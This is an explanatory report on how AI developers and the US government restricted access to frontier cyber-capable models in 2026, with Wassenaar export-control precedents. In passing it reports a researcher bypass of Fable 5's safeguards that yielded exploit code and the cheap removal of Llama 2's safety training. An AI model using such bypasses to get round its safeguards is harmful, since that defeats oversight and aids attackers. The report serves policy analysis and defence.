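# Designing access restrictions for AI models that must be renegotiated with every new generation

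## What are access restrictions on AI models, and why does each new model reopen them?

An access restriction on an AI model is a rule that limits which people or organisations may use the model or some of its capabilities. The company that built the model usually writes the rule, though a government can request or impose one. In April 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began applying such rules to their most powerful systems. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, and OpenAI its GPT-5.5-Cyber, to security organisations that each company had approved, the trade magazine R&D World (2026) reported. OpenAI also restricted its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in a similar way because of biosecurity concerns. Organisations approved for access are known as trusted partners.

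These restrictions apply to frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Within weeks or months a stronger model appears, and companies, governments and partners have to decide again who may use it. The hard part is writing terms that still make sense after several new models.

### Remote access and model weights

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most users instead send requests to a copy on the company's servers, either by typing into a website or through software that connects to an application programming interface (API), and never receive the file.

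*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory of AI release on the difference between a model as information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a model as a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. In this arrangement, which Shevlane calls structured access, technical and bureaucratic controls on users' interaction with the system prevent harmful use and stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get round the controls. An early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which approved users could reach through a web page or an API but could not download.

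Access restrictions rely on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose and with which capabilities. Some are built into the software, such as safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests), and others are procedural, such as vetting applicants. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls, since a user who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

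Disclosing only part of the "how to" knowledge about a model cannot enable the good uses without also enabling harmful ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers thought its outputs were too often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

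A developer can revoke remote access to a model but cannot revoke a download. According to Toh and Jain, a company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit its rate, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded, and the holder can pass the copy on. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, therefore cannot reverse that decision later. Even remote access is only partly reversible, because a user whose account is closed keeps whatever the model has already produced, including a list of unpatched flaws.

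*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to AI models: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman saw the main trade-off as one between concentrating power and reducing risk, since tighter access leaves the benefits and decisions with fewer people. The restrictions of 2026 combine staged release with remote access. A small group uses the model first on the company's servers, and the group may or may not grow. Because the company keeps the weights, it can still loosen or tighten access.

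### Why defenders go first

Cyber capability is dual-use. When a model finds a security flaw in software, a defender can use the result to write a patch, and an attacker can use it to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders also use exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first. A filter that looks only at the request therefore often can't tell a defender from an attacker. If the developer blocks such requests for everyone, defenders lose the tool, but if it allows them for everyone, attackers gain it. The 2026 programmes addressed this by sorting users instead of requests.

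Defenders need access to a strong flaw-finding model before attackers get it because patching is slow. Defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers can use it to look for all the flaws that are still undiscovered. A head start lets defenders find and fix some of those flaws first.

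Early users of Mythos found many vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for the model. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for much of the web, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. R&D World reports that across roughly 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Mythos also wrote working exploits on its own.

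Those counts are good evidence that the tool works when defenders use it. They are weaker evidence that anyone is safer, since a flagged flaw stays open until someone repairs it, and only Mozilla's is a count of repairs. The head start also leaves out any hospital or small software firm outside the group, which depends on the same flawed code but can't use the model to find the flaws. It is temporary, too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026. The value of early access depends on how many flaws get repaired in that time.

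### Why a restriction does not carry over

The simplest reason is that a restriction usually names a product. The terms for Claude Mythos, for example, don't cover its successor. The evidence behind the terms is just as narrow. Toh and Jain stress that a safety evaluation tests one specific model, and that passing is little evidence about versions that other people make by retraining it. The same caution applies to a successor from the original developer, which is also a different model. Until someone tests it, the old results support at best a guess about what it can do.

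A drafter can describe a class of models instead of naming each one. The US government tried this in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The term covers models that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. The scheme is voluntary, and R&D World noted that the administration still had to work out the definition. A class outlasts any one product, but the parties then have to renegotiate the threshold.

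Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) uses a single score of general ability that combines many tests. In early June 2026, two companies had a model above 50 on that scale. By 17 July six did, and the top three models came from different companies and were within three points of each other. A restriction set at 50 in June to single out the two leaders would therefore have covered six companies six weeks later. This is only an illustration, since the score measures general ability and not cyber skill, but a fixed threshold on any rising scale will behave in much the same way. The alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier and restricts, for example, only the few strongest models. A model would then drop out of the restriction once enough others overtook it, even though its abilities hadn't changed. That is harmless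 if defenders have used the intervening time well but reckless if they haven't, and the ranking doesn't measure their progress.

The right restriction also depends on more than a model's capability. Two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if only one has safeguards that hold up under attack. Under Toh and Jain's proposal, a system gets the widest access its tier allows if it has passed the relevant danger tests and its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. So a stronger model with better safeguards might reasonably go to more people than its weaker predecessor did. Conversely, if someone finds a reliable way around the filters of a model already in use, there is a case for tightening access even without a new model. Shevlane made a related point in 2022, that a technology's effect depends on things that change after release, such as what other tools exist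 alongside it and how inclined people are to misuse it.

The parties' interests also change, so an agreement that suited all of them for one model may suit hardly any of them for the next. A company that is the only one with a dangerous capability loses little business to rivals by holding it back, and may gain some goodwill from the government. Once a competitor sells something comparable, the same restraint loses the company customers and protects hardly anyone. The commercial pressure is considerable. In the spring of 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model to about $0.44 per million input tokens (fragments of words), compared with $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Trusted partners also have an interest in keeping their advantage over firms that were left out, and those firms will press for access.

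### How little time there is between models

R&D World reported in June 2026 that the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases had been 49 days so far that year, against about 170 days in 2023. Both figures come from a tracker the magazine did not name, so it is unclear what counted as a frontier release. If they are right, a company that used to release a new best model about twice a year now does so about seven times. The 30 days of early government access in the executive order would take up about three-fifths of a 49-day gap.

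Many of those releases are small improvements, and not every one is a new generation, meaning a model or version capable enough to reopen the question of who may use it. Using Artificial Analysis data, the venture investor Tunguz found that large frontier gains, of three points or more on the index, have come about 3.5 months apart. The monthly number of releases has been flat since November 2025. If only the large gains count, the parties face a serious renegotiation three or four times a year. That is still quick for anything that involves governments, but it is about half as often as every seven weeks.

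A second measure of pace comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its unit is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first pay skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success. In simplified form the chance of completing a task that takes a human a time *t* is

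p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer and *h* is the 50% time horizon: at *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the system works alone for two hours, and in fact it usually finishes much sooner.

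*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put growth over the previous nine months at about sixfold, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. At that pace the horizon grows nearly elevenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier pace. If restrictions were reviewed annually, which would be frequent by the standards of most regulation, each review at the faster pace would cover models with more than ten times the horizon of those considered at the last one.

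These time horizons do not measure danger. The tasks are mostly ordinary technical work with clear success criteria, and the horizon does not account for safeguards, who is using the model or how well the targets defend themselves. A horizon measured on one kind of work also does not apply to others. In the same January note, METR reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Individual estimates are rough as well. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also getting harder as the models improve.

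METR's time horizon trend is much more reliable than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the human testers really needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas one plausible kind of systematic error shifted individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore a sound basis for deciding how often to review a restriction, but a poor one for deciding whether a particular model falls under it. Testing is also slow, since a single evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, a sizeable part of a 49-day gap.

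A restriction meant to outlast one model therefore needs terms that a deal over a single product can leave out. Its drafters have to decide what triggers a review, how long the restriction lasts if nobody acts, how new users gain access, and on what terms a partner leaves or loses access.

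## What happened when access was settled model by model in 2026?

None of the access deals that companies and governments made in 2026 settled all of those points in advance. From April to November, the parties worked out answers one model at a time and changed some of them.

### April: the companies write their own terms

Anthropic made the first of these access arrangements on 7 April, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.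 It promised a public report within 90 days.

The restriction on Mythos Preview had no end date, and Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It hoped to offer later models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could catch their most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic alone would judge whether the safeguards were good enough for wider release.

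OpenAI based access on who the user was. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme had begun in February, partly as an identity check that let security workers use its ordinary models with fewer refusals. On 14 April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced higher tiers for people and teams willing to do more to prove that they were defenders. Customers in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. At first it went only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, while OpenAI kept its standard models broadly available. The company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI still had to choose the first recipients, but its stated aim was to replace such choices with objective checks.

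This difference in design mattered as soon as a new model arrived. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April. On 7 May it began a limited preview of a new cyber variant, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described the same programme at work on the new model. Anthropic had built Glasswing around one model and expanded it by adding organisations. It admitted another 150 on 2 June, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic was also working on something closer to OpenAI's approach. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* described a plan to let many more organisations use Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks through a separate Cyber Verification Program.

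Companies still controlled the access lists, but by 1 May Washington had begun shaping policy on who could use the most advanced systems, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The government also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

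### June: the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer. When Fable's filters caught a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's system passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The release seemed to meet the condition Anthropic had set in April, since the public now had a Mythos-class model, with safeguards replacing the partner list as the way to limit misuse.

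That arrangement lasted three days. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to export either model or make it available to any foreign person. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to the text reprinted in News Times (2026). Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a given export now needs a licence, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

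Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that applying the directive's standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release, because no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks (techniques for getting round its safeguards).

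Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same problems, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, not the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

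Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government's position is harder to assess. A bypass that yields little today may still mean that the safeguards are weaker than the developer believes. Officials may have been thinking of that, or of the earlier worry about partners with links to China.

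Two weeks of daily talks produced a partial exemption. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. Semafor reported that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex to the letter. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list at any time and bring back the licence requirement, according to The State of AI. Organisations that were not on the list could not tell from it how to qualify.

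The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than Anthropic's filters. It also reversed the logic of the 9 June launch, when the filters had made a public release acceptable.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 came back only for the approved US organisations, even though the licence requirement was gone, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the remaining American and foreign Glasswing partners. In August Anthropic widened access again, partly by building Mythos 5 into its own code-scanning service and into partners' products, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*.

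### What Anthropic gave in return

The most concrete change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that it stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, and if weaker models could do what the bypass had made possible, the new classifier can't have made the public much safer. But it gave both sides a specific change to cite when the controls were lifted.

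Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It would give officials early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It would also report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. These commitments cover future models, unlike anything in Lutnick's letter of 12 June. But the parties could still dispute how terms such as "materially advance" apply to the next model.

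Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first criterion. A government using the scale would have had a weaker case for the June order, so officials have a reason to want a role in the scoring.

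It is unclear how much any of this affected the decision. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what steps had satisfied the government. People familiar with the talks told them that Brown had met Lutnick and that Amodei had stayed in the background, which reduced friction. Anthropic was then in a separate dispute over the military use of its models with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. If the choice of negotiator affected the result, the settlement is a poor guide for the next company in the same position.

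### GPT-5.6: a request before launch

The government stepped in earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first such request to an American AI company ahead of a launch. OpenAI had been planning an open release but agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic.

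Accounts differ on who picked the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that their "participation has been shared with the government", while Axios's source called them government-approved. Quartz (2026) reported roughly 20 partners and described the list as government-curated. OpenAI controlled the list only if it could choose partners without the government's approval.

The preview covered a family of three models, and its treatment of Terra, the middle one, shows how imprecise the parties' restriction was. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public. Unless Terra's cyber skills were stronger than its general performance suggested, a restriction based on capability would have allowed its public release on the first day. Terra was held back with the flagship, Sol, because it belonged to the same release.

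CAISI tested the models while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The Commerce and Treasury secretaries and the National Cyber Director also took part. On 7 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported, citing a source, that the administration had given its approval. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, after 13 days.

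A White House official denied giving any green light, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing out that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing. This may well be legally correct, since OpenAI had received a request, not an order. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that OpenAI must have had Anthropic's experience in mind when it agreed. The Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic's best models off the market, so refusing would have looked risky whatever the executive order said.

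OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step. It said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default, and it hoped to work out a repeatable process for later models. One model's lead can also be short. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. About three months later, Sol was on sale to everyone, with safeguards, despite similar results on at least one exploit test.

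### July and August: who chooses the partners?

In mid-July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun deciding which organisations could use frontier models. The partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for its cyber model, would need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that one source expected the approvals to run through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) relied on the same CNBC report, so it does not independently confirm the story.

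A White House official answered that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This does not contradict CNBC's main claim, because approving the names on a partner list is different from approving a release. The annex to the 26 June letter shows that officials had approved such names at least once. The only evidence that they continued to do so after the controls on Mythos 5 ended comes from CNBC's unnamed sources.

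Members of Congress could not tell what the rules were either. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration what criteria it used to impose, narrow and lift restrictions, which officials were responsible, and how a company could contest a decision. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went over its framework for vetting models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it. A repeatable process may therefore have existed from August onwards, but customers, allies and rival developers outside the group could not check whether a particular decision had followed it.

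### Autumn: standing programmes and shorter waits

Google set up its own trusted-partner scheme, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September. The program opened with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version of the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash for security researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases the next day, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

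Google initially restricted access to the whole of a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. When it announced the model on 28 October, it gave access first to a subset of cyber defenders and planned to widen it gradually through Fairwind. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing and promised developers, businesses and consumers access "as soon as possible", without giving a date. They got it on 10 November, when Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced the general release.

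The wait was 13 days, the same as for GPT-5.6. Two cases are too few to establish a norm, and Google had not committed to any period. Both waits were much shorter than the 30 days of early government access that the executive order allows, although testing may have started well before either announcement.

Anthropic meanwhile abandoned the single-model programme. On 6 October it relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, open to applications from security teams, and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them, Specialized Access. According to a notice added to Anthropic's Glasswing page, the programme covered Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and "new models moving forward". None of Anthropic's earlier terms had covered future models in this way.

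Test results published the following month help explain the change. Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on two of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests (67.6% to 61.7% and 81.3% to 78.3%), according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Mythos name no longer identified the company's most capable model for security work. Approved users received a setting in which the safeguards blocked less, and Anthropic could offer that setting on any of its models.

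In November, Anthropic again released one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 for broad use with safeguards and Mythos 5.2 for organisations that had passed verification. Biologists now had their own verification programme. Access to Mythos was by then open to application, and Mythos 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price for Mythos Preview.

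*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra went to paying ChatGPT users and developers on the same day, 17 November. OpenAI did not stage the release by partner group. One possible reason is that GPT-6 Astra had already gone through a phased rollout and officials or the company saw its successor as a modest step. The government's framework is unpublished, so outsiders can only guess.

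### The rounds compared

| Model and date | Who set the terms | Who had access during the restriction | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic | Glasswing partners | 63 days, with no public release | Mythos 5 succeeded it |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, 14 April | OpenAI | Vetted defenders in the top tiers | 23 days to the next cyber variant | GPT-5.5-Cyber followed it under the same programme |
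| Claude Fable 5, launched 9 June | Commerce Department, from 12 June | Nobody | 19 days | Talks and a new classifier, after which Commerce lifted the controls |
| Claude Mythos 5, launched 9 June | Anthropic, then Commerce | Nobody for 14 days, then listed US institutions | 18 days under export controls; Anthropic's own limits continued | Commerce lifted the controls; Anthropic widened access in August |
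| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | About 20 partners | 13 days | CAISI testing, talks and changes by OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October | Google, alongside voluntary government testing | Selected cyber defenders | 13 days | Google opened it to everyone |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | Anthropic | General users, with safeguards | No partner-only period | Not applicable |
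| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Anthropic | Organisations that pass verification | Still in force | Not applicable |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | OpenAI | Paying users and developers | No partner-only period | Not applicable |

The companies' own vetting and release procedures carried over best from one model to the next. A developer that had vetted a hospital group or a software maintainer for one model did not have to repeat the process from scratch for the next, and Glasswing members moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and then into the October programme. The practice of selling one version with strong safeguards and reserving a more permissive one for approved users also lasted, and all three companies had adopted it by September.

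Monitoring requirements also lasted. In April OpenAI warned that users of its permissive models might lose the option of zero data retention, because it wanted to see how they used the models. In June Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, and it kept that as the default for Mythos 5.2, with an exception for some verified customers. Data retention is a minor term compared with who gets access, but it changed little across several models, probably because it depends on how a company detects misuse and not on how capable a particular model is.

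The government was much less consistent. Commerce acted after Anthropic's launch, while two White House offices acted before OpenAI's. Officials exempted more than 100 institutions for Mythos 5 on the same day that about 20 partners received GPT-5.6. The evidence sufficient to end a restriction also changed. Anthropic could show a classifier that blocked one known technique, while Altman spoke only of "many changes". Foreign partners had the least to rely on, since the June exemption left them out and Anthropic had to raise their access with the government again after the controls ended.

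No restriction in the table started with an end date. Lutnick's ran "until further notice", OpenAI promised general access "in the coming weeks", and Google said "as soon as possible". Most of the waits were short, but partners and customers could not have known that beforehand. Anthropic's October terms are better on this point, because a verified organisation can expect to be considered for the next model too. But they are one company's terms, which Anthropic can rewrite, and they would not protect its users from another letter like the one of 12 June.

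## How do countries update a shared export-control list?

Governments usually restrict exports of sensitive goods through a control list, which names the goods, software and technology that need an export licence. A country that controls an item alone achieves little if buyers can get it from another country, so countries that make similar things try to agree on one list. For conventional weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), they do this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has a secretariat in Vienna. Its 42 member states include the United States, Japan, India, Russia and most of Europe, but not China.

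The Arrangement's lists bind members politically but not legally, as Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes*. So to update a list, the 42 member governments first agree on a text, and then each has to enact it itself. Members also cannot block one another's export licences, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

### From a proposal to a law

A change begins with a form. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes its thirteen sections, which include the current and proposed wording, a technical justification, whether countries outside the group already supply the item, whether governments could control it in practice, and a proposed review date. The idea often comes from a company whose foreign rivals trade freely, a defence ministry that has spotted a gap, or a licensing officer who sees exporters misreading a definition, but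 only a state can submit the form. Members consider about 60 proposals in an average year.

National delegations then negotiate the proposals in the Experts Group. They meet formally twice a year, usually for two weeks at a time, and negotiate informally in between. They set up small working groups for difficult proposals and poll every state on its position at the end of the first session. Company engineers may attend, but only as part of a national delegation, and must represent that state's interests. If the experts can't agree on a proposal, they may take it up again the following year. By an unwritten rule, a sponsor must withdraw a proposal that has failed for three years and can bring it back only after reformulating it.

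The plenary, a two-day meeting usually held in the first week of December, makes the formal decision, and every member has to agree. Most of the officials who attend were not directly involved in the drafting, so the experts try to settle political objections beforehand.

Enactment is the second stage. Evans found that it takes no time in countries that use the Wassenaar lists as written, and almost a year in those that have to translate the text or fit it into a different structure. The US Commerce Department issued rules in May 2019 and October 2020 for certain emerging technologies that the previous plenaries had agreed to control. The first of those plenaries met on 5–6 December 2018, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2018 Outcomes* (2018). The European Union took longer, enacting the 2024 decisions on 14 November 2025, according to the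 University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. AEB's *Check your material master* dates the next annual update to 19 November 2026.

| Plenary | Who enacted the changes | Date of publication | Time since the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | United States (selected items) | May 2019 | Over 5 months |
| December 2019 | United States (selected items) | October 2020 | 10 months |
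| December 2024 | European Union | November 2025 | Over 11 months |
| December 2025 | European Union | November 2026 | Over 11 months |

These lags start only after every member country has agreed. Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch, who oversaw US export controls in the Clinton administration, estimate that adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years. They published the estimate in late 2024 in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If a country is then slow to enact the change, the total approaches four years.

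### CoCom and the computers that outgrew the list

Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), had more power. Seven Western states set it up in 1950 to keep strategic technology from communist countries. To sell a controlled item to one of those countries, an exporter needed approval from both its own government and the committee. If a French company wanted to sell a controlled computer to China, for example, another member could veto the sale.

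CoCom's members disagreed most about what belonged on the lists. The United States at times wanted to deny the Soviet bloc anything that would strengthen its economy, while most European members wanted to control only goods of direct military value. The members cut the lists heavily in 1954 and 1958, then left them largely unchanged for about twenty years. Granting exceptions let them put off a revision for years, but the number of requests grew with trade. Licensing officials in Paris considered the requests every week, and by 1990 many thought that these meetings could no longer keep up. The backlog helped force a revision, and at a high-level meeting members overrode the normal review process and replaced the list of industrial goods with a much shorter one.

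Computers caused particular trouble because CoCom had to define how powerful a machine could be before its export needed a licence. New designs kept falling outside the definition, so the drafters changed it repeatedly in the 1980s. They eventually chose "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. They had invented this measure for the list and no manufacturer used it, so companies had to run new tests on their machines to find out whether they needed a licence.

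Wassenaar inherited the measure. Evans reports that in the 1990s a change took around two years to get from proposal to national law. A computer's performance was likely to double in that time, so negotiators had to guess how powerful the computers on the market would be when their threshold took effect. If they guessed too low, they would hold up ordinary trade. Then grid computing let people link ordinary machines into a supercomputer of any size, which made a limit on single machines mostly pointless.

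The same guess would be much harder for AI. A proposal filed in March 2024 and agreed that December would have reached EU law about 20 months after filing. METR's time horizons would grow roughly fiftyfold over that period at their recent pace, compared with a doubling for the computers of the 1990s. Nobody proposes to write time horizons into a control list, but a drafter who chose any similar measure would have to forecast just as far ahead.

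### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The closest precedent for restricting models with strong cyber skills is a control that Wassenaar adopted in December 2013. Companies were selling hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents and journalists, and the members wanted to require a licence for such sales.

The controls covered systems and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with "intrusion software", and the technology required to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The definition of intrusion software has two parts. The software must be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that outside instructions can run.

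The last part describes most exploits, including those defenders write. Because the control also covered the technology for developing such code, a researcher who explained a new exploit to a foreign software maker could be exporting a controlled item. A security firm that sent its testing tools to an office abroad could be doing the same. Safekipedia's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that companies including Google and Facebook feared the rules would make security problems harder to find and fix.

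American researchers raised most of their objections only in May 2015, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule to enact the control. The reaction was so hostile that the department shelved the proposal and the United States went back to Vienna to renegotiate a text it had accepted. Members made the main changes at the December 2017 plenary. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". Commerce issued its rule in October 2021, with a new licence exception for legitimate cybersecurity exports.

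An uncontested proposal can go from submission to the plenary in nine months. This correction came four years after the 2013 version was adopted, and the United States took nearly four more years to enact it. One reason the correction took so long is that, under consensus, the existing text stands until every country agrees to change it. EU countries had already enacted the 2013 version by the end of 2014, so they had a working control and less reason to reopen it. The new text was also harder to write because negotiators had to distinguish attackers from defenders by purpose, which a technical list is not designed to do. The people who best understood the problem also had no seat of their own in the Experts Group.

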